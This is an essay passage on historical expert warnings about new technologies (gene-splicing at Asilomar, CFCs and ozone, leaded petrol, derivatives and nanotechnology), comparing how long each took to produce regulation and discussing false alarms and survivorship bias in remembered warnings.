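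In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* that asked researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other spliced in genes from animal viruses. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, they asked only that nobody undertake work with other animal DNA lightly, not that it stop.

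The signatories had no evidence that the technique had harmed anyone. They worried that the new molecules might be infectious, and their letter, as quoted in *Trust in Science*, warned that the molecules' properties "cannot be completely predicted in advance". They were asking for a halt to experiments that they and their rivals were eager to do. Two of them, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, also had a stake in the technique's success. They had invented its most useful form, Stanford applied for a patent on their method that November, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976.

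Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records that everyone observed the moratorium. Time's *Doomsday* found the nearest precedent in 1939, when physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that might help Germany. Szilard led that effort, which collapsed within months because a group in Paris published anyway. The biologists had an easier task because they asked for a pause of only months, until a conference could meet, and researchers who waited did not risk letting Germany build an atomic bomb first.

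The conference brought about 150 scientists and some lawyers and journalists to Asilomar, California, in February 1975. The meeting was ill-tempered. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to end the pause without new rules. Lawyers then told the audience that laboratories might have to pay damages if someone fell ill, which made people take the discussion more seriously.

The participants agreed that researchers should plan containment into every experiment and match it to the estimated risk, according to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*. *CRISPR as agent* describes the four levels of physical containment they set out. For riskier work, they also wanted researchers to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory, so that an escape would do little harm. Their agreement let most experiments resume and left the most dangerous on hold.

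### Guidelines without a law

In June 1976, 23 months after the letter, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed guidelines based on these ideas. The NIH was the largest public funder of medical research in the United States, and a university that broke the guidelines could lose its grants. Companies that took no federal money did not have to follow them, although many said they would.

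Members of Congress tried to close that gap in 1977 and 1978 with more than a dozen bills. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted a national commission to regulate the research, including research in companies. Many of the biologists who had welcomed the guidelines lobbied against the bills. They had some new evidence from tests suggesting that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* could hardly survive in the human gut. None of the bills passed, and the NIH soon began to relax its guidelines.

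The only binding rules on companies came from a few state and local governments. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the city council halted the riskier work at Harvard and MIT in 1976 and asked a board of residents, most with no scientific training, to study the question. Scientists had feared that laypeople would panic, but the board decided that the research could go ahead under conditions slightly stricter than the NIH's. The council made those conditions law in 1977.

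Critics think the biologists used Asilomar to keep control. *Reconsidering Asilomar*, published in *The Scientist* 25 years later, called the participants "an elite group", and they came by invitation. The historian Susan Wright argued in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that the organisers reduced a political question to a technical one about containment. They left out biological weapons and human genetic engineering, though the latter was already an open question in the early 1970s, according to *A Controversy On Tape*. On this view, scientists accepted mild rules early to avoid strict ones later, and the fate of Kennedy's bill suggests the strategy worked.

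Berg replied in *Nature* in 2008 that the organisers had deliberately left out the wider questions because they had only a few days and laboratories needed an answer about safety. He also thought that admitting journalists had won public trust, and pointed out that decades of experiments had caused no known public health disaster. The safety record supports him on containment, but we cannot tell from it whether outsiders would have chosen different questions.

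His defence is stronger on weapons than on human genetics. A treaty banning biological weapons came into force a month after the conference (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*), so governments were already dealing with that danger. But the treaty had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly built a huge weapons programme in breach of it. Berg also conceded that an agreement like Asilomar's is much harder to reach once companies dominate a field.

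### Ozone: a forecast from chemistry

The chemists' warning about ozone concerned an established industry. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) pushed deodorant out of spray cans and cooled refrigerators, and manufacturers liked them because they react with almost nothing. In *Nature* in June 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland of the University of California, Irvine, argued that this was the problem. Since nothing near the ground destroys the gases, they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks off chlorine atoms. Each atom then attacks ozone, the form of oxygen that shields living things from that light, in two steps:

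Cl + O3 → ClO + O2

ClO + O → Cl + O2

The reaction does not use up the chlorine atom (Cl), so one atom can destroy around 100,000 ozone molecules. Less ozone would mean more skin cancer. The gases last for decades, so damage would continue long after production stopped.

Molina and Rowland had no product to sell. When they published, nobody had measured any loss of ozone, and the industry emphasized this. DuPont, the largest producer, called the idea an unproven theory, but in 1975 it also promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making the chemicals if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health.

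American agencies banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, four years after the paper. They acted on a forecast, but replacing CFCs in sprays was cheap. Butane and propane worked as propellants and cost less, and roll-on deodorants needed no propellant. Many shoppers had already given up sprays, and the maker of Johnson's Wax had dropped CFCs in 1975. Refrigerators and air conditioners had no easy alternative, and the agencies did not restrict CFCs in them.

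For several years afterwards, the case for doing more weakened. American national academy panels estimated how much of the world's ozone would eventually be lost if production continued at about the same rate. The estimate was about 7% in 1976, 16.5% in 1979, 5–9% in 1982 and 2–4% in 1984. DuPont largely stopped looking for substitutes in the early 1980s because, without a new law, nobody would buy a more expensive chemical.

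### The hole, the treaty and DuPont

In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels over their station had fallen by about a third since the 1960s. No model had predicted the drop. In September 1987, twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, promising to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that did not join.

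When diplomats signed the Montreal Protocol, scientists had not yet established that CFCs caused the ozone hole. The decisive measurements, from aircraft flying into it, came out two weeks later. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, insisted in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the talks relied on the global forecasts and left the hole aside. The political scientist Karen Litfin replied in *Ozone Discourses* (1994) that the hole had made delegates far readier to accept precautions, whatever their stated reasons. She is probably right, because the forecasts had been available for a decade and had led to little beyond the ban on spray cans.

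Industry had also softened its position before Montreal. In September 1986 the alliance of American CFC users and producers said it could accept international limits, and DuPont said substitutes could be ready in about five years if rules created a market for them. CFCs made up only about 2% of DuPont's sales and had become a cheap commodity with many producers. The business scholars James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that DuPont expected to gain from a ban because it could sell a new, more expensive product that smaller rivals could not easily copy.

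DuPont probably responded to scientific evidence as well as profit. On 4 March 1988 its chief executive, Richard Heckert, wrote to three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts in production. On 15 March an international panel reported that ozone had also fallen over the northern latitudes where most people live. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making the chemicals. Its commercial prospects can hardly have changed in those three weeks, so the panel's findings probably explain the timing. Substitutes better explain why DuPont could afford to stop.

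In 1990 governments agreed to phase out the chemicals completely by 2000, and they later moved the deadline for rich countries to 1996. Every member of the United Nations has since joined the treaty, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

### What the three warnings had in common

In each case, the people who first understood the technology gave the warnings, and they could point to something specific for officials to regulate: uranium, a short list of experiments, or a few chemicals from a few dozen factories. Officials who doubted the scale of the danger still knew what a rule would cover.

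The rules also required powerful people to give up fairly little. The American government took no business from anyone when it claimed the uranium, and Genentech was two months old when the NIH published its guidelines. DuPont had other products and a replacement in development. International control of the bomb, the rule that failed, was the only one that would have required a powerful government to give up something it badly wanted.

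Rules were usually stronger where the evidence of damage was stronger. Biologists had no evidence that gene splicing had caused harm, and the rules they got were conditions on research grants. A prediction that CFCs would damage the ozone layer was enough to get them removed from spray cans, but countries agreed to a treaty limiting CFCs only after scientists discovered the Antarctic ozone hole, and DuPont decided to stop making them only after ozone losses were found further north. After Hiroshima, the US government took a monopoly over nuclear technology.

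Other patterns would also fit these three cases, which were chosen because rules followed. Warnings that failed may have had the same features. In the 1920s, American doctors warned about lead in petrol, a single chemical that was made by few companies and already known to be poisonous, but drivers kept buying leaded petrol for another 70 years.

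## Past warnings that were overridden or overtaken: leaded petrol, derivatives and nanotechnology

The doctors who warned about leaded petrol in the 1920s lost the argument for about half a century. In 1998 an American regulator questioned the fast-growing derivatives market, but her view did not prevail until 2010.

### Leaded petrol

Thomas Midgley, a General Motors chemist, discovered in 1921 that adding a little tetraethyl lead to petrol stops engines from knocking, which happens when fuel burns too abruptly in the cylinder. An engine that doesn't knock can compress its fuel harder and get more work out of it. In October 1922, four months before the first sale, the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead from exhausts would hang in the air of busy streets. Needleman and Gee report in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that when the Surgeon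 General asked the company about the danger, Midgley replied that it had given the question "very serious consideration", though it had no experimental data.

The most persistent critic was Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale who had worked on poison gas during the First World War. He turned down an invitation from General Motors to study the additive because he wanted an unbiased investigation. The US Bureau of Mines took the company's money and agreed to submit its draft reports for approval. Henderson refused to join that study too. Soon afterwards he lost his contracts with the Bureau and with Standard Oil, General Motors' partner.

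In October 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died within about a week, and another 35 showed severe neurological symptoms. New York City then banned leaded petrol. In February 1925 Henderson pressed by letter for an official investigation (Henderson 1925), and the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, called a conference for 20 May. The Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, which sold the lead additive, suspended sales shortly before the conference.

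The deaths proved that the concentrated additive could kill the people who made it. Drivers, garage workers and passers-by would meet it only in diluted petrol or as exhaust dust. Nobody had good evidence about the risk to them, so Henderson estimated how much lead people would inhale on busy streets. He started from the known level of carbon monoxide in street air and calculated that exhaust would carry about 1 milligram of lead for every 0.8 litres of that gas. Someone who breathed 4,000–5,000 litres of air containing one part of carbon monoxide in 10,000 over ten hours would inhale 0.4–0.5 litres of the gas and about half a milligram of lead. He cited an estimate that 1 milligram a day would almost certainly cause poisoning. He admitted that some of the lead would stick in the exhaust system, according to the US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference to Determine Whether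 or Not There Is a Public Health Question* (1925).

Robert Kehoe, the doctor who presented the company's research, had found lead in the excreta of men who had never worked with it, and thought such amounts unimportant. Howard Haggard of Yale answered that the lead must have come from leaded petrol. But Kehoe had tested these men in Columbus, Ohio, because nobody sold leaded petrol there. Joseph Aub of Harvard had a better objection, that his own laboratory found no lead in normal people. Decades later, independent scientists showed that ordinary people did carry lead, as Kehoe had found, but at hundreds of times the level before the industrial revolution. His mistake was to infer that because lead was common, it was harmless.

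The two sides disagreed most about the burden of proof. Frank Howard, speaking for the company, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" that might make a gallon of petrol go 50% further, and said it would be wrong to abandon it merely out of fear. Aub calculated that adding lead to all American petrol would spread 50,000 tons of it over the country each year, and wanted proof of safety first. Alice Hamilton, Harvard's expert on industrial diseases, doubted that anyone could control lead across a whole country when even careful factories had never fully controlled it. She asked for a substitute, and pointed out that British chemists had found one for an aircraft coating in wartime after it killed 12 workers.

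Cumming had no legal power to ban the additive. The delegates dropped a clause calling for sales to stop and praised the company for having suspended them. They also asked for a committee of seven to report by January.

The committee therefore had about seven months to study a poison that accumulates in the body over years. It examined 252 men, found no definite signs of harm in drivers after about two years of exposure, and saw no good grounds for a ban. Sales resumed in 1926. The committee had urged the government to continue the research, but Congress never paid for it, and for about four decades nearly all the research came from industry or from scientists it funded.

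The US Environmental Protection Agency ordered the first cuts in 1973, partly on health grounds. Carmakers also needed unleaded petrol because lead ruins the platinum in the catalytic converters they were about to fit to reduce other pollution. Average blood-lead levels in the United States then fell as the use of leaded petrol fell, according to *Lead in petrol* (1990), an article in a World Health Organization journal. Henderson had lacked this evidence. Britain ended general sales of leaded petrol on 1 January 2000, nearly 17 years after its government first promised to (Lean, 1999).

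Ethyl alcohol would also have prevented knocking, according to the BBC's *Why did we use leaded petrol for so long?* But anyone could distil alcohol, while General Motors and its partners, including DuPont, controlled the lead additive, so the profits from a switch in 1925 would have gone to others. DuPont was willing to stop making CFCs 60 years later because it had a profitable replacement of its own.

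### Derivatives: a regulator's questions

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as a share, an interest rate or the price of wheat. Some derivatives trade on public exchanges, which require deposits from both sides. By the 1990s banks were also making huge numbers of them privately, "over the counter", and no regulator could see the whole market.

Brooksley Born, who had practised derivatives law for years, headed the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the small agency that oversees futures exchanges. On 7 May 1998 the agency issued *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (CFTC, 1998), which contained questions but no rules. Born said in the press release (CFTC, 1998) that the market had changed so much that the agency had to review its regulations. As evidence of harm, she had the heavy losses that companies and local governments had suffered on private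 derivatives in the mid-1990s, but nothing as dramatic as a financial crisis.

The heads of the Treasury, the Fed and the SEC objected the same day. In *Joint Statement by Treasury Secretary Robert E. Rubin*, Rubin, Greenspan and Levitt (1998) expressed "grave concerns" and questioned whether she had the authority. Her colleagues had already argued with her at an April meeting, which POGO's *How the Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives* describes from newly released documents.

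Born's opponents had a serious legal argument. Under American law, most futures contracts were valid only if they were traded on an exchange. The SEC insisted that ordinary swaps (contracts to exchange one stream of payments for another) were not futures. If Born's agency decided that they were, any bank losing money on a swap might claim that the contract was void and refuse to pay. Opponents could also suspect her of wanting more authority for her agency. The legal doubt was a reason for Congress to clarify the law, but Congress could have done so and still given some regulator the power to monitor the market.

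Congress began to consider bills to restrain the CFTC. On 24 July, Born told a House committee that its bill would stop the agency from acting even in an emergency (Born, 1998, *Testimony of Brooksley Born*). Six days later she urged senators to be equally careful about a Treasury proposal.

In September, the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management was about to fail. It had started the year with under $5 billion of its own money and held derivatives with a face value of more than $1 trillion. The New York Fed persuaded 14 banks and brokers to rescue it with $3.6 billion. Congress still barred the CFTC from writing new rules for six months, and Born left in 1999.

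The leaders of the agriculture committees then asked the President's Working Group, a panel of the main financial regulators, for recommendations. At a U.S. Senate hearing, the chairman said the request had followed the fund's near collapse, but he also mentioned that the CFTC might regulate on its own. The panel's findings were unanimous because Born's successor agreed with the others. In December 2000 President Clinton signed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act, which exempted most private derivatives from regulation.

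The ozone hole had made diplomats readier to act on an older warning, but the near collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management did not build support for Brooksley Born's warning about derivatives. Perhaps this was because the rescue worked without public money, so her opponents could say that the industry had looked after itself. The strong economy and rising stock market also helped their case.

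### Derivatives: a financier's warning

Warren Buffett's letter to Berkshire Hathaway's shareholders in early 2003 is the closest precedent for financiers who warn about their own field. He called derivatives "financial weapons of mass destruction". Berkshire had acquired a derivatives dealer when it bought the insurer General Re in 1998, and closing that dealer eventually cost it about $400 million. Buffett was therefore writing from experience, and the warning was somewhat embarrassing for him. He also had no rival product to sell.

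He also explained that many contracts oblige a company to hand over cash or bonds as security if credit-rating agencies downgrade it. A company in trouble must then find money when it is least able to, which can lead to further downgrades. Five years later this happened to the insurer AIG. It had sold credit default swaps, which work like insurance on bonds, to cover securities backed by American home loans. Agencies cut its rating on 15 September 2008, the contracts required it to hand over billions of dollars it did not have, and the government lent it $85 billion the next day. Public commitments to AIG peaked at about $182 billion.

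Buffett's letter got a great deal of attention but had no visible effect on the law. Greenspan said in a speech that spring that the benefits of derivatives had exceeded their costs. Congress gave regulators broad powers over swaps only in July 2010, after the financial crisis, through the Dodd-Frank Act. The law requires many standard contracts to go through clearing houses, which stand between the two sides and collect collateral from both.

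Berkshire itself used derivatives heavily in those years. It received $4.9 billion for promising to pay out if share indexes stood below certain levels 15 or 20 years later. At the end of 2008 it reported a paper loss of $5.1 billion on those contracts. Buffett had negotiated terms under which Berkshire seldom had to post security, which protected it from the spiral he had described. But in 2010 the company lobbied against a clause in the reform bill that might have required security on existing contracts.

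Buffett could have acted as he did and still been sincere, because he thought the contracts were dangerous to people who misjudged them or could not find cash in a panic, and he did not count himself among those people. Heads of AI companies reason in much the same way when they say the technology is dangerous and that they should be among those who build it. Buffett may have been right about his own company, but AIG's managers had also been confident, and they were wrong.

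It is harder to say how much difference Born's rules would have made. The market for credit default swaps was small in 1998, but by the end of 2007 the swaps had a face value of $62 trillion. The official inquiry into the crisis, on which Born sat, concluded that the 2000 Act had helped cause it, but the inquiry's Republican members dissented and gave more weight to other causes. The losses began with bad home loans, which Born's agency did not oversee. In October 2008, Greenspan told a congressman that he had been "partially" wrong about regulating derivatives.

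### Nanotechnology

Nanotechnology is engineering at the scale of molecules, usually below 100 billionths of a metre. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Eric Drexler imagined tiny machines that could build copies of themselves. If each machine took 1,000 seconds to make a copy, one machine would become more than 68 billion in ten hours, after 36 doublings. In the worst outcome, which he called "grey goo", runaway machines would consume every living thing. Ball, in *Nanotechnology in fact and fiction*, mentions one estimate that this would take three or four hours.

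Hardly anyone outside the field worried about nanotechnology until Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, wrote about it in *Wired* in April 2000. He also feared genetic engineering and robotics, and asked scientists to give up the most dangerous lines of research. Joy was rich and had no nanotechnology business, so he had little to gain or lose. Nobody had built the machines Drexler described or knew how to, so Joy relied on Drexler's reasoning and some conversations with other technologists.

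The doubling calculation also leaves out the atoms and energy that self-copying machines would need, and the waste heat they would give off. Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher who took the danger seriously, calculated in 2000 that machines working slowly enough to avoid obvious warming would need about 20 months to consume the biosphere, which would leave people some time to respond. Surrounding molecules would also constantly bombard machines this small. Living cells use this movement to carry their materials around, but miniature versions of ordinary machinery would have to work against it. Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* (2004) concluded that visions of machines devouring the Earth were "probably wide of the mark".

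Prince Charles, now King Charles III, entered the debate in 2003, and newspapers reported that he feared grey goo. The science journalist Highfield found it "depressing" that the prince had let himself be influenced by a man who seemed to oppose scientific developments by reflex. In July 2004 the prince wrote that he had never used the phrase and thought the idea belonged in science fiction. *When small is not always beautiful* reported that he was worried about a lack of supervision and feared that nanotechnology could "offer similar upsets" to thalidomide, the drug that caused birth defects around 1960. Journalists had turned a moderate warning into an extreme one, which allowed his critics to dismiss both.

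Later that month *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), a study the British government had commissioned from the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering, treated the two fears separately. Its working group saw no prospect of self-copying machines in the foreseeable future. But it was concerned about nanoparticles, such as those in sunscreens, because a substance can be more toxic as tiny particles, and it recommended more research and limits on exposure.

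The European Union passed a law in 2009 requiring cosmetics companies to label nanomaterials and notify the authorities about them. As of 2026 nobody had built a machine that could cause grey goo, so no government has needed rules against it. Joy's defenders can say that he gave no date, but that also makes his warning impossible to disprove. In June 2004 a news story in *Nature* quoted Drexler as wishing he had never used the term "grey goo". In a paper that year in the journal *Nanotechnology*, he and Chris Phoenix argued that factories would have no reason to build machines that could copy themselves in the wild.

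### How often warnings are false alarms

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* is the largest collection of such cases. The agency published the first volume in 2001 and a second, with 20 new case studies, in 2013. In most of the cases, including asbestos and leaded petrol, governments ignored good early evidence. For the first volume, the editors also looked for cases of unnecessary precaution and invited industry to suggest some, but found none they thought strong enough to include.

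Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the second volume, tried again. They collected 88 cases that other writers had called false alarms, many of them from books by critics of environmental regulation, and judged that only four were:

- the American government's plan to vaccinate everyone against swine flu in 1976
- the American rule of 1977 that required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin
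- long American restrictions on treating food with radiation to kill germs
- extra maize planting in 1971 in case a crop disease returned

President Ford committed $135 million to a swine flu vaccination programme. About 40 million people received the vaccine and some died of its side effects, but the epidemic never came. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. Hansen and Tickner think the decision was defensible given what scientists knew in 1976.

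Four in 88 is a low count, especially as the critics had reason to list their best examples, but Hansen and Tickner counted a case only if a government had acted on the warning and later evidence gave at least 67% confidence that the danger was not real. An opinion piece published by Cambridge Network objected to the first condition, and the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism shows why. Large studies found no link, and frightened British parents had fewer children vaccinated, so it was a false alarm by ordinary standards. Hansen and Tickner left it out because no government restricted the vaccine.

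They also classed about a third of the cases, roughly 29, as scientifically unsettled. If half of those turned out to be harmless, the count of false alarms would rise from four to nearly 20. About another third were real dangers, so writers who complain of false alarms are often wrong about them. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently. Their low count of false alarms suggests that governments seldom regulate a danger that proves to be imaginary. It doesn't measure how many warnings are false, since most false warnings probably never lead to a rule.

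### Six warnings and their delays

The table compares these three cases with the earlier warnings about the atomic bomb, gene splicing and CFCs. It shows the time from the first clear warning to an official, or from publication if the warning was public, until the first national or European rule.

| Case | Who warned | Warning | First rule | Lag | What the rule left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
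| Nuclear energy | Manhattan Project scientists | June 1945 | August 1946 | 14 months | International control |
| Gene splicing | Biologists who did the work | July 1974 | June 1976 | 23 months | Companies without federal grants |
| CFCs | University chemists | June 1974 | 1978 | 4 years | Refrigerators and air conditioners |
| Nanotechnology | A software executive | April 2000 | November 2009 | 9½ years | Self-copying machines |
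| Derivatives | A financial regulator | May 1998 | July 2010 | 12 years | Some currency contracts |
| Leaded petrol | Chemists and doctors | October 1922 | 1973 | 51 years | Lead already in soil and dust |

The lags depend on what counts as a rule. Counting from the warning to New York City's ban would cut the lag for leaded petrol to about two years, and counting to the Montreal Protocol would raise the CFC lag to 13. The nanotechnology lag is almost meaningless, because the rule addressed a different danger from the one Joy became famous for warning about.

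The two longest delays involved products that were already making money for companies that had no replacement to sell. That fits the earlier cases, where rules came quickly when powerful people had little to lose from them. Visible damage had a less consistent effect. Workers' deaths led to safer handling of the lead additive but not to a ban, and a hedge fund's near collapse was followed by a law that loosened control of derivatives.

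### Why remembered warnings are a poor sample

These six cases cannot show how often warnings are right or how often they work, because people are more likely to remember warnings that came true. Suppose experts issue 1,000 warnings, of which 50 are correct. If historians later write about 80% of the correct ones and 2% of the mistaken ones, their books will contain 40 correct warnings and 19 mistaken ones. A reader would conclude that about two-thirds of such warnings come true, when only 5% do. Henderson is famous because lead turned out to harm millions of children, and histories of public health would leave out a professor who raised equally careful doubts about a harmless additive.

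A correct warning can also look mistaken if people act on it and prevent the harm. Engineers warned that computers storing years as two digits would fail at the start of 2000. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong. Some people concluded that the danger had been imaginary and others that the repairs had worked, and both were probably right about some of the computers. Similarly, if the ozone chemists had persuaded everyone in 1974, the Antarctic hole that confirmed their warning might never have formed.

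The delays have a similar bias. The table can give a delay only for warnings that eventually led to a rule, so the average leaves out those that governments never acted on and makes governments look quicker than they are.

A fair test would choose warnings without regard to how they turned out. Researchers could list every serious warning about a new technology in, say, the newspapers of 1990, then check whether each harm occurred and whether a rule was adopted. Allan Mazur's *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004), one of the books from which Hansen and Tickner took their cases, comes closer to this than most histories, because Mazur checked health scares from 1948 to 1971 against later evidence. Even his method would miss warnings that no journalist noticed at the time and those made in secret, like the Franck Report.
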